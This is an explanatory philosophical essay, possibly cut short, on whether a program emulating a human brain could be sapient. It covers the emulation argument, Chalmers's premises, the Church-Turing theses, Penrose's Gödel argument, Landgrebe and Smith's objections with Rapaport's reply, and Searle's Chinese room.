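# Could a Sufficiently Optimised Program Run a Sapient Mind?

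## What is the argument that a program could run a sapient mind?

The human brain is a physical organ, and people think with it. Many people conclude from this that a computer that simulated a brain closely enough could think too, so a program with human mental abilities is possible. This reasoning is usually called the emulation argument. Fabiano summarises it in *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, an entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research): whole brain emulation seems feasible, so human-level AI must be feasible too.

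Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A human brain is a physical system, and it thinks.
2. A computer could simulate that system in as much detail as its behaviour depends on.
3. The simulation would do what the brain does.
4. So there is some program that is sapient when a computer runs it.

Sapience means the general ability to reason, learn, plan and understand at the level of an ordinary adult human. A system is conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that system. A sapient program might or might not be conscious, and the four lines above don't settle which. Someone who doubts that a simulated brain would feel pain can still accept that it would reason and plan as a person does.

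The conclusion is only that such a program exists, in the way that a solution to an equation exists before anyone has solved it. This is easier to defend because nobody has to know what the program looks like, how large it is or how to write it. For the same reason, the argument gives very little help in working out how small a sapient program could be.

### Programs, simulations and emulations

A program is a finite list of instructions for a computer. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time. The mathematical model is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. An ordinary laptop can do the same work until its memory runs out. So if any computer could simulate a brain, an ordinary one with a great deal of extra memory could do it too, though slowly, and its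 hardware would not have to resemble a brain.

The remaining worry is that brains do something no computer can. According to the physical Church-Turing thesis, a universal computer can compute the behaviour of any physical system, including a brain, to any required accuracy. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an Oxford technical report, treats this thesis as the basis for brain emulation, but adds that the thesis, even if true, does not show that the computation is feasible.

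They also distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the inner chain of causes that produces them, at some chosen level of detail. The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets a new computer run software written for an old one. The emulator tracks the contents of the old machine's memory and how its processor changed them. It leaves out the voltages in the chips, because modelling them would take a lot of computation and add almost nothing.

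In their formal version, a system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

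Taken strictly, this definition would exclude brains. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference grows until the copy and the original diverge. They therefore relax the standard. Brains are noisy, and if a model's errors are smaller than the noise, nobody could in practice distinguish its course from one the original might have taken.

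*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model (a program that learns to produce text by finding patterns in existing text) trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Since sapience depends on abilities, a program that reached all the same abilities by other means would also count as sapient. The argument starts from emulation because copying the causes of an ability gives some reason to expect the ability to carry over to untested situations.

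Brain emulation means a simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce the behaviour and abilities of that kind of brain. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the term "person emulation" for a copy of one particular mind, which is much harder to get right. The argument requires only that the emulated mind be sapient, not that it match a particular person's.

Emulation also needs little theory of how the brain works. On Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, an emulator requires a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. It could run before anyone had explained why a piece of cortex is arranged as it is. The argument therefore doesn't require anyone to understand how thinking works, and it is fair to say that nobody does. It does require knowing which details to include, which Zanichelli and colleagues treat as an open question.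 Besides neurons and their connections, they list hormones, the brain's non-neuronal glial cells and the diffusion of signalling molecules among the things that could turn out to be necessary.

### Chalmers's version, premise by premise

The standard formal statement comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, who used it as the first stage of a longer argument about machines that design more intelligent machines. In paraphrase:

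- (i) The human brain is a machine.
- (ii) Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
- (iii) If they do emulate it, there will be AI.
- (iv) So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to what sapience means above. For this argument, he measures intelligence only by behaviour and dispositions to behave. That lets him postpone the objection, which he credits to John Searle and Ned Block, that a perfect imitation might still have no mind.

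In premise (i), a "machine" is a complex system whose parts and their interactions follow laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine in this broad sense, and Chalmers sees no good evidence that the brain is an exception, although he does not regard the matter as entirely settled. A dualist who holds that something non-physical steers the brain would reject this premise.

Premise (ii) is stronger than its support. Chalmers derives it from two claims: that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and that following them closely enough would emulate any machine. If both are true, an emulation could exist, but it does not follow that people will be able to build one. Chalmers supports that further step by appealing to the general progress of science, which keeps improving both the understanding of biological machines and the ability to simulate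 them, with no limit in sight. This is a reasonable bet, but it is a bet about future progress rather than a claim about what physics allows. The work so far is at an early stage. Zanichelli and colleagues describe human-scale simulations as feasibility tests, and the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its individual connections is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

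Premise (iii) is nearly true by definition, because an emulation reproduces the approximate patterns of human behaviour, and anything that does so counts as AI in Chalmers's sense. Some critics replied that intelligence also depends on having a body and a culture. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that builders could supply both, either by giving the AI a robotic body and placing it among other intelligent systems or by simulating its surroundings along with the brain. He concedes that this may take more resources, so a working emulation may require resources for a body and surroundings to act in, as well as for the brain.

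A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers mentions disasters, disinclination and active prevention. For example, a nuclear war could wreck the necessary technology, or people could decide that human-level AI was a bad idea and forbid the research. The argument needs the clause about defeaters because having a capacity doesn't guarantee using it. Chalmers holds that someone with a capacity will use it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. He admits that the line between lacking a capacity and facing unfavourable circumstances is blurry, since a shortage of resources could count as either.

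Chalmers's argument allows for an AI that is not a program. Roger Penrose has argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers disagrees, but adds that even if Penrose is right, engineers might build an artificial system that exploits the same processes. That would preserve Chalmers's conclusion, but it would not show that a program could be sapient. To show that, one must also defend the physical Church-Turing thesis, at least as it applies to brains.

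Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. In his later reply he allowed roughly a century for simulating individual cells and their connections well, another for whatever structure remained, and a third for bodies and environments. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Even if all these figures were wrong, the claim of possibility would stand. Chalmers also offers an argument from evolution and lists machine learning as another route to human-level AI. If machine learning produced it, his conclusion would come true with the emulation premise still untested.

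### The brain in figures, and how to count computing

The adult human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry most of its fast signals. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces this figure to a count of four male brains, which supports an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second count, of five elderly women, gave 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for estimates of computing, which differ by factors of thousands.

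Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), and his summary of it, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), are the usual starting points for estimating the brain's computing power. The summary gives 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The lower number, a hundred trillion, is a little over a thousand per neuron. The brain uses about 400 kilocalories a day according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, or about 20 watts.

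Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a computer performs per second. Each operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Carlsmith warns that speed is only one of the things a computer needs. If it cannot hold the necessary data in memory or move them quickly enough, its arithmetic units sit idle.

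Running a mind is also a different task from making one. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition program that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture. Training it, which means adjusting its internal numbers on many examples until it performs well, took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. Making a brain emulation would largely involve scanning a brain and turning the scans into a model. The emulation argument is only about running a mind, and a computer might have ample power to run a sapient program even if nobody had the program.

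### Enough is not the same as least

A condition is sufficient for a result if it guarantees the result, and necessary if the result cannot occur without it. If a taxi will certainly get a traveller to the station, taking it is sufficient for getting there, but not necessary, because the traveller could walk. Leaving the house is necessary but not sufficient.

If the emulation argument works, emulating a human brain is sufficient for a program to be sapient. The argument doesn't support the claim that every sapient program must emulate a brain.

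The same gap appears when the question is about amounts. Carlsmith's summary uses a bridge as a comparison. Suppose you want to build a bridge over a river, and the only one you know of is made of 100,000 bricks. You can conclude that the minimum is at most 100,000 bricks, but not how much lower it might be, because you studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building.

In symbols, let R be the computing resources on which a brain emulation runs, and let M be the least on which any sapient program could run. The emulation is itself one of the programs over which M is the minimum. Therefore

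M ≤ R.

R is an upper bound on the minimum, M. The bound holds whether R/M is 1, in which case the emulation is already as efficient as a sapient program can be, or a billion. Narrowing the gap from below would take a lower bound L ≤ M, an amount below which sapience is demonstrably impossible. This is much harder to establish, because one working example is enough for an upper bound, while a lower bound must hold for every possible program, including those nobody has thought of. Carlsmith similarly notes that, in his own estimates, it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is required.

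The inequality is meaningful only under two conditions. First, R and M must refer to the same speed, because an emulation running at a thousandth of human speed needs far fewer FLOP/s. Second, if FLOP/s is the only resource being compared, the others must be realistically limited. With an absurdly large memory, a program could look up a stored response to every possible situation and do almost no arithmetic. Carlsmith therefore assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the processor busy, but not "unrealistically extreme abundance".

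Optimisation is the obvious way to look for a program that needs fewer resources than R. Optimising a program means changing it so that it does the same job with less time, memory or energy. A programmer could in principle start from a brain emulation and remove whatever its abilities did not depend on. It is unknown how much could be removed, or whether "the same job" should cover only the program's behaviour or also what goes on inside it.

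### Three senses of "possible"

Disputes about sapient programs often depend on what "possible" means, and the word has at least three senses. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, which rules out a married bachelor. It is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. Travel faster than light is logically possible but, as far as anyone knows, physically impossible. Something is achievable if people could bring it about with the knowledge, materials and time they will have. A brick bridge across the Atlantic may be physically possible, but it is not achievable. Everything achievable is physically possible, and everything physically possible is logically possible, but the reverse is not true in either case.

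Chalmers's second premise needs the extra support from scientific progress because it is about what people can achieve, whereas the argument at the start of this section is about physical possibility.

Whether a computer can reproduce everything a brain does is a question of physical possibility, because it depends on the laws of nature. How much computing an emulation needs, and how much less might be enough, are also questions of physical possibility, although the price of hardware affects what people can achieve. Small brains and efficient AI programs already exist, so they are possible in every sense, but it is uncertain what they imply about the physical possibility of small sapient programs.

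Whether a simulated brain would have a mind is partly a question of logic, because philosophers disagree about whether a perfect imitation without a mind is a coherent idea. It is also partly a question about which systems have minds under the actual laws of nature. Both questions arise again when someone optimises the simulation and asks whether it still has a mind. A proof that the program has a minimum size could use a mathematical theorem to show that a smaller program involves a contradiction, or a thermodynamic limit to show that a smaller program is physically impossible.

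Some string of ones and zeros might be a short program that could run a sapient mind on a modest computer, even if people could never complete the search needed to find it.

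## What follows from the premise that brains are not magic?

The emulation argument begins with the claim that the brain is a physical system. In informal debates about AI, people put this more bluntly, saying that brains are not magic, and many think this settles the matter. When someone on an internet forum asked for strong evidence that a computer could run a human-level intelligence, another participant answered that either it was possible or everything we know about physics and human biology was wrong. In a separate thread, a commenter reasoned that anyone who accepts that the brain is physical must reject every argument that physical systems cannot do what brains do, but added that a machine that did so might have to be something other than a digital computer.

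If a sapient machine might have to be something other than a computer running a program, then the fact that brains are physical does not show that a program could be sapient.

A 2023 forum essay on the dangers of AI uses the premise to argue that governments should set very low limits on unlicensed computing power, because about eight billion living people prove that roughly 20 watts is enough for dangerous thinking. Their existence does prove that 20 watts can power a thinking brain, but not that it can power a chip running a thinking program. A brain works by moving ions and molecules, and no physical law guarantees that a chip can do the equivalent work with as little power.

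### Four claims inside one premise

People who say that brains are not magic may mean any of four things:

1. The brain is a physical system, and nothing non-physical does its thinking.
2. A universal computer could compute the brain's relevant behaviour as accurately as necessary.
3. That computation would fit on hardware that people could build.
4. The simulation would keep whatever organisation mental states depend on.

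In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on how to assess whether AI systems are conscious, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat the last three as separate supports for computational functionalism, the view that mental states depend on the computations a system performs. They regard each as open to challenge on its own.

Someone can accept that the brain is physical and still reject the rest of the argument, because a physical system might do something that no program can do. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, describe an imaginary example that uses the halting problem, the task of telling for any program and input whether the program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. In the example, two computers are placed in a region of extreme gravity so that one runs forever while only an hour passes for the other. The slower-ageing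 computer writes down "never halts" while the other runs the program. If the program ever stops, the second computer sends a signal, and the first changes its answer. After an hour the first computer's answer is correct, even though the second may have run forever.

Physicists have proposed placing such a machine near a huge, slowly rotating black hole. Critics reply that the signal might destroy its receiver, and that an endless computation might need endless memory, and therefore endless matter and energy. Nobody thinks brains contain anything like this. But the example involves no magic, and if the laws of nature permit it, a physical system can do something no program can. Whether brains do so depends on their particular physics.

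A computable process may also take far too much computation to run in practice. Describing n quantum particles, each with two possible states, takes up to 2^n numbers on an ordinary computer. For 300 particles that is about 10^90 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. As Chandaria and colleagues note, a brain whose workings depended on quantum effects across many particles could be computable in principle but beyond any classical machine that people could build.

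Finally, two programs can give the same results but work differently inside. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* with two ways of sorting a list. Bubble sort keeps swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the pieces and joins them. Anyone who sees only the sorted list cannot tell which program produced it. If a mental state depends on the method as well as the result, a simulation could match a brain's behaviour but lack the state. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) therefore limits its defence of simulated minds to systems that realise the relevant causal organisation, which excludes a device that only plays back a recorded sequence of states.

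This last worry applies less to sapience than to consciousness, because sapience is defined by abilities. The case for a sapient program therefore depends mainly on whether the brain's behaviour is computable, and the case for ever running one also depends on the hardware.

### Turing's thesis and the physical thesis

People who think computability has already been proved usually have the Church-Turing thesis in mind. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed it independently in the 1930s, when a "computer" was a person who did sums by rote. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute whatever such a person can work out by an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes an effective method as a finite number of exact instructions. Long division is an effective method because a person with enough paper can do it without any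 insight.

The Church–Turing thesis is about procedures that people can follow, and it leaves open what their neurons are doing. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) examines arguments from the thesis to the conclusion that the mind is computational, and finds them unsound. These arguments assume that the brain's operations are effective procedures, which is what they were supposed to show. Pigliucci (2013) similarly criticises people who treat the computational theory of mind as mathematically proven.

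The emulation argument depends on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which comes in several strengths. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, distinguishes a modest version from a bold one. Copeland and Shagrir adopt the distinction and add a "super-bold" version.

- Modest: a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes.
- Bold: a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy.
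- Super-bold: a Turing machine can also answer every question about a physical system's behaviour, including questions about its whole future.

The modest version is too weak for the emulation argument because it covers only systems that compute, and it is disputed whether the brain does. The super-bold version is stronger than necessary. A simulated solar system can show where the planets will be on any chosen date even if no program can decide whether their orbits will stay stable forever. Likewise, a computer could simulate a person even if it could not determine whether she would ever say a certain word, given unlimited time.

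The argument needs the bold thesis, but only for brains, so the premise is safer than it may look. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that it is unknown whether any of the three theses is true, but most of the threats to the bold thesis come from exotic physical systems. If a black hole could solve the halting problem, for example, the bold thesis would be false, but a program could still simulate a brain.

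Copeland and Shagrir report that the known laws of physics mostly give rise to computable functions. The best-known exception concerns the wave equation, which describes how sound and other waves spread. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that some computable starting conditions lead to uncomputable results. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that such conditions are so complicated that they are unlikely to arise naturally, and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal places. So the theorem shows that the laws alone don't guarantee computability, but it gives no reason to expect uncomputable behaviour in a brain.

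In other cases, the problem is the method of simulation. When physicists simulate some theories of particles on a grid, an unwanted symmetry appears. Some people took this as a sign that the universe is not computable. Aaronson points out in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?* that a piece of physics isn't noncomputable just because the first method someone thought of fails.

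The physicist David Deutsch gave the physical thesis one of its best-known forms in 1985. *Fundamental Physics and Computation* quotes his version, in which a universal computer operating by finite means can "perfectly" simulate every finitely realisable physical system. An ordinary Turing machine cannot do this for quantum systems, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer, whose own parts obey quantum rules and which can therefore simulate other quantum systems directly.

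Deutsch's machine can compute only the functions that an ordinary computer can. An ordinary computer can also approximate standard quantum mechanics to any chosen accuracy, but the resources it needs grow exponentially, as described above. A quantum computer may need far fewer. If brains turned out to depend on large-scale quantum effects, a sapient program might therefore be practical only on a quantum computer.

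### Gödel's theorem and Penrose's physics

The philosopher J. R. Lucas made the best-known argument that minds outdo programs, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it. It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Suppose that a program M generates exactly those statements of arithmetic that a certain mathematician can establish. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that is true exactly when M never generates it. If M is consistent, meaning that it never generates contradictory statements, then it never generates G, so G is true. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and so establish G, which contradicts the assumption that M generates everything she can establish. The same reasoning applies to any program, so Lucas and Penrose conclude that no program reproduces what she can do.

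The weak step is the claim that she can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* M is consistent, and M can generate that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that M is consistent. If M describes her own reasoning, it might be as complicated as her brain, and she has no way to check it for hidden contradictions. She might also be inconsistent herself, since mathematicians make mistakes and sometimes hold conflicting beliefs. Penrose answers that he means what mathematicians can establish in principle, once they have corrected their errors. But the argument is then about an ideal mathematician, and a brain emulation doesn't have to match an ideal that no brain has reached.

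The argument also confuses two levels of description, the program and the mind it simulates. An emulator's program calculates the states of simulated neurons. It can follow its rules perfectly while the simulated mathematician gets a sum wrong, just as a working calculator displays a wrong total if someone types in the wrong figures. Gödel's theorem would limit a program that printed only proven theorems, but it puts no special limit on a program whose simulated mathematician guesses, makes mistakes and changes her mind.

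Penrose also needs some physical process in the brain that no program can reproduce, and known physics includes no such process. He proposed "objective reduction", in which gravity might make quantum states collapse. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Chandaria and colleagues describe the dispute that followed. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum states in the brain would last only 10^-20 to 10^-13 seconds, whereas the activity of neurons takes 10^-3 to 10^-1 seconds, at least ten billion times as long. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed the calculation, and researchers have recently reported experimental evidence of quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature, though these results are contested.

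Even if those experiments hold up, they would not establish Penrose's view. Ordinary quantum effects are computable, so he would still need new physics, evidence that the new physics is not computable, and evidence that thinking depends on it. His argument has a gap, so it is weak grounds for accepting all of this.

Chalmers replies that if brains rely on unusual physics, engineers could exploit it too. This supports the possibility of artificial minds, but it doesn't show that an ordinary program could run one. If thinking needed noncomputable physics, no program could reproduce it, and estimates of how many operations per second a mind requires would be meaningless. If thinking needed only ordinary quantum effects, a suitable program would exist, but running it might require a quantum computer.

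### Continuous quantities, chance and chaos

Digital computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, while voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain seem to vary continuously. According to Chandaria and colleagues, Hava Siegelmann proved that some artificial neural networks could compute functions beyond any Turing machine if their connection strengths were exact real numbers. The infinitely many digits of such a number can contain an infinite amount of information, including the answers to problems that no program can solve.

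A real synapse would have to hold those digits steady and let them affect what the cell does, but synapses are noisy. If noise blurs the strength of a connection by one part in a hundred, the rest of the brain could reliably respond to only about seven binary digits of it. A computer can easily store seven digits, or seventy. Further digits might well exist in nature, but noise would prevent them from carrying the answers that Siegelmann's networks need.

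Piccinini raises the more abstract objection that, in a continuous world, most physical quantities have values that no Turing machine can take as an exact input, because there are more real numbers than finite strings of symbols. Copeland and Shagrir agree that this refutes any thesis that demands exact values, but reply that the bold thesis requires only a chosen degree of accuracy. For example, to find the sum of two lengths to within a thousandth of a metre, a computer needs each length only to within half of that. The same method works for any process in which small enough errors at the start cause only small errors at the end.

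True randomness in physics would not by itself prevent a program from simulating a brain. Church proved in 1940 that no program can generate an infinite, truly random sequence, so if the universe contains unlimited true randomness, some of what it does is not computable. But a simulation of a brain would not need to reproduce the same random events. Aaronson's *On whether we're living in a simulation* frames the physical thesis as a question about simulating physics "at least probabilistically", which means that the program must give each outcome the right probability. Anyone who distrusts a program's pseudo-random numbers could attach a physical source of random digits to the computer.

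In a chaotic system, small errors grow. Copeland and Shagrir describe a particle that bounces between mirrors in a box so that any error in its position doubles every round. Predicting even roughly where it will be after k rounds requires knowing its starting position to within 2^-(k+1) of the box's width. For ten rounds, that is about one part in two thousand. For a hundred rounds, it is about 4 × 10^-31, which in a box a metre wide is a distance far smaller than a proton. The motion follows a simple computable rule, but no measurement could give the starting position that accurately.

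If brains are chaotic in this way, copying a person's brain today won't let anyone predict what she will be thinking next month. Sandberg and Bostrom's relaxed standard for emulation does not require such predictions. A weather simulation soon diverges from the actual weather but still produces the usual kinds of rain, wind and cold fronts. An emulated brain could likewise diverge from its original and still think as people typically do.

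This reply covers small random errors, like those the brain's own noise causes, but not mistakes in the rules. If a model slightly misrepresents how synapses strengthen with use, the error may push every simulated cell in the same direction until the network falls silent or goes into a permanent seizure. The most determined recent attack on the argument centres on whether people can find rules good enough to avoid this, which is a question about biology and measurement.

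### Landgrebe and Smith's case against the argument

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold that no machine will ever have general intelligence at the human level. They make this case in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and defend it against two lines of criticism in a paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They describe their position in the paper as a version of strict materialism, so they already agree that brains are not magic, and saying so does not answer their argument.

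Landgrebe and Smith start by distinguishing logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, from complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, respond to context and have no fixed set of possible states. They count the human body and brain as complex systems. A computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. If nobody can construct an adequate model of the brain, they argue, no amount of computing power will reproduce what the brain does.

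Landgrebe and Smith formalise this using the idea of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average of one case over a long time equals the average of many cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But one good round and one bad round together multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, so almost everyone who keeps playing loses about 5 per cent a round in the long run. The group average is a poor guide to any individual's future. Landgrebe and Smith believe that human life is non-ergodic in a much deeper way, and that a system trained on past examples of it is therefore not guaranteed to cope with what comes next.

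Landgrebe and Smith then turn to the physicalist reply, which says that the brain is a finite physical system whose state changes according to the laws of quantum mechanics, and that by Deutsch's principle a universal quantum computer could simulate those changes to any desired accuracy. A closed system changes by the operator U(t) = e^(-iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the energies and interactions of all its parts. They make three objections to this reply.

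Landgrebe and Smith say that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that present-day physics supports it only for artificial or highly idealised settings. They are right that it is unproven, and Copeland and Shagrir reach the same verdict about the thesis in general. But an unproven thesis may be true, and Landgrebe and Smith don't identify any process in the brain that would violate it. They explicitly say they are not claiming that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known.

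Their main objection is that nobody could ever know H and the starting state for a brain. Both would have to cover roughly 10^26 interacting particles, together with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Scientists have no such model and no idea how to begin measuring such a state. This seems to be a decisive argument against copying a brain particle by particle.

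This argument has much less force against emulation as its supporters conceive it. Sandberg and Bostrom propose to copy a brain at whatever level of detail its abilities depend on. If that level were the synapse, there would be at most about 10^15 items to record, a hundred billion times fewer than the brain's 10^26 particles. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that any such shortcut exists. They argue that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to be working, as the effects of brain disease and psychoactive drugs show. Those effects show that a model must include a good deal of chemistry, but not that it must include the position of each molecule. A living brain constantly exchanges water with the blood, and the person's abilities survive the replacement of many of its particles.

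The remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory, one of the courses of events the system might have followed, and would not be a model that could predict an open environment. This is true, but a person's life is also a single trajectory, and people have no such model either. Landgrebe and Smith themselves define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such an environment without preparation. If a simulated brain received new information through cameras and microphones and responded as a brain would, it would have that ability to the same degree as the original.

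Non-ergodicity doesn't stop a computer from simulating a process. A few lines of code and some random numbers can reproduce exactly how Peters's gamble affects individual players. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, and they may be right. But the difficulty with real systems is that people don't know the rules, and non-ergodicity doesn't add to that difficulty.

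The rest of their paper concerns machine learning. They accept the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, but reply that this doesn't show training would ever find the right network. They also argue that the tests companies use to measure AI progress are unreliable, citing OpenAI's audit of a popular programming test, which found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it examined. They write that bad tests weaken the evidence that machines have general intelligence, but aren't evidence that machines cannot have it.

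### Rapaport's reply

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches, responded to the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is a complex system, but objects that they use "cannot" in two senses. In the epistemic sense, people cannot model complex systems because they know of no mathematical method for doing so. In the logical sense, no such method could ever exist.

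In their book, Landgrebe and Smith claim a logical impossibility and compare it to the halting problem. Turing proved his result by showing that a program that solved the problem would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. He finds detailed evidence that present methods fall short, qualified by words such as "known" and "existing" where the argument would need "possible". To exclude future methods, Landgrebe and Smith appeal to the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that people before Newton and Leibniz could have dismissed the mathematics of physics on similar grounds.

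He also questions whether a perfect model is necessary. Landgrebe and Smith require self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable. People misunderstand jokes and respond badly in emergencies, and we still consider them intelligent. Every model leaves things out, and this often makes it more useful. A balloonist who tried to track each atom of gas would have more information than one who read the temperature and pressure, but wouldn't fly the balloon any better.

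For the same reason, chaos and individual detail matter less than Landgrebe and Smith suppose. They write in the book that the results of any approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". That would ruin an attempt to forecast what one person will do, but Rapaport, borrowing an observation from his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro, notes that human intelligence covers a range and an artificial system only has to get within it. He adds that brain emulation may not be the only way to get there, so proving emulation impossible would not prove AI impossible.

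Landgrebe and Smith's argument may also prove too much. They include steam engines and computers among the things whose full physical behaviour cannot be modelled exactly, yet people build both. An engineer only needs an accurate model of the features that make the machine work.

Rapaport's criticism of the logical claim succeeds, and the newer paper does little to repair the gap. Landgrebe and Smith still present their thesis as "modal and universal", but their decisive step is a prediction about human ability, since they write that they do not think the human mind is capable of creating the mathematics required. They also allow that simulation could be possible in principle, though they hold that the necessary models will never be available in practice. So they do not refute the conclusion of the emulation argument, which says only that a sapient program exists. They dispute Chalmers's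 stronger premise, that people will one day be able to emulate a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith have a better case against that premise than Rapaport allows. He shows that a partial model might be enough, and he asks how small the gap between the model and the brain would have to be, but he does not answer. He hopes that future mathematics will help, and they cite Feynman and Heisenberg as grounds for doubt, but neither appeal settles the question. If a simulation built from neurons, synapses and a manageable amount of chemistry behaved like a healthy brain, the 10^26 particles would turn out to be irrelevant. If every such simulation failed until its builders added another layer of molecular detail, Landgrebe and Smith could be right that nobody will ever emulate a brain, even though nothing in physics forbids it.

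## Would a simulated brain have a mind?

Suppose that Landgrebe and Smith are wrong about what people can achieve, and that someone builds a faithful emulation of a human brain. Every neuron has a simulated counterpart that responds to its inputs as the original would, and the emulation controls a real or simulated body. Would it behave as a person does? Would it understand what it was saying? Would it be conscious?

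The emulation argument requires a yes only to the question about behaviour, because sapience is defined by abilities. These include understanding in the everyday sense, which a teacher checks by asking a pupil questions about a story. Philosophers who deny that a computer could understand anything usually have a stronger sense in mind. They mean that its states would lack intentionality, which is the property of being *about* something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather.

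Consciousness matters more for how people ought to treat an emulation. If an emulation feels nothing, deleting it may be no worse than deleting any other program. Chandaria and colleagues describe the harms of being wrong in either direction. People who wrongly took an AI system to be conscious might divert resources to it from humans and animals, or grant it rights that made it harder to monitor for safety. If they wrongly took it to be unconscious, they might delete or punish a being that suffers, and could do so on a huge scale, because computers can copy such a being and run the copies fast. Behaviour alone may not show whether a system is conscious, since Chandaria and colleagues hold that intelligence and consciousness can in principle exist without each other.

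### Searle's Chinese room

The most famous argument that a program could not understand comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His example is a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't mention this. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

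Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the sheets contain a story and some questions, or that the symbols he returns are the answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is doing everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding, because a program deals only with the shapes of symbols, and shapes don't give symbols a meaning.

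The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book and the sheets of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that nothing in him would understand it either.

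That last step is doubtful, because a part of a person can have an ability that the person lacks. A person's immune system responds differently to a virus it has encountered before, though the person may have no idea which virus it is. This doesn't prove that the memorised program understands Chinese, only that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle the question. Searle also argues that nothing in the program connects the symbol for a hamburger with actual hamburgers.

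Searle also argues that connecting the room to a robot wouldn't give the man inside any understanding of the symbols. If some of the symbols came from the robot's camera and others moved its legs, the man would still be matching shapes, without knowing that he was steering anything.

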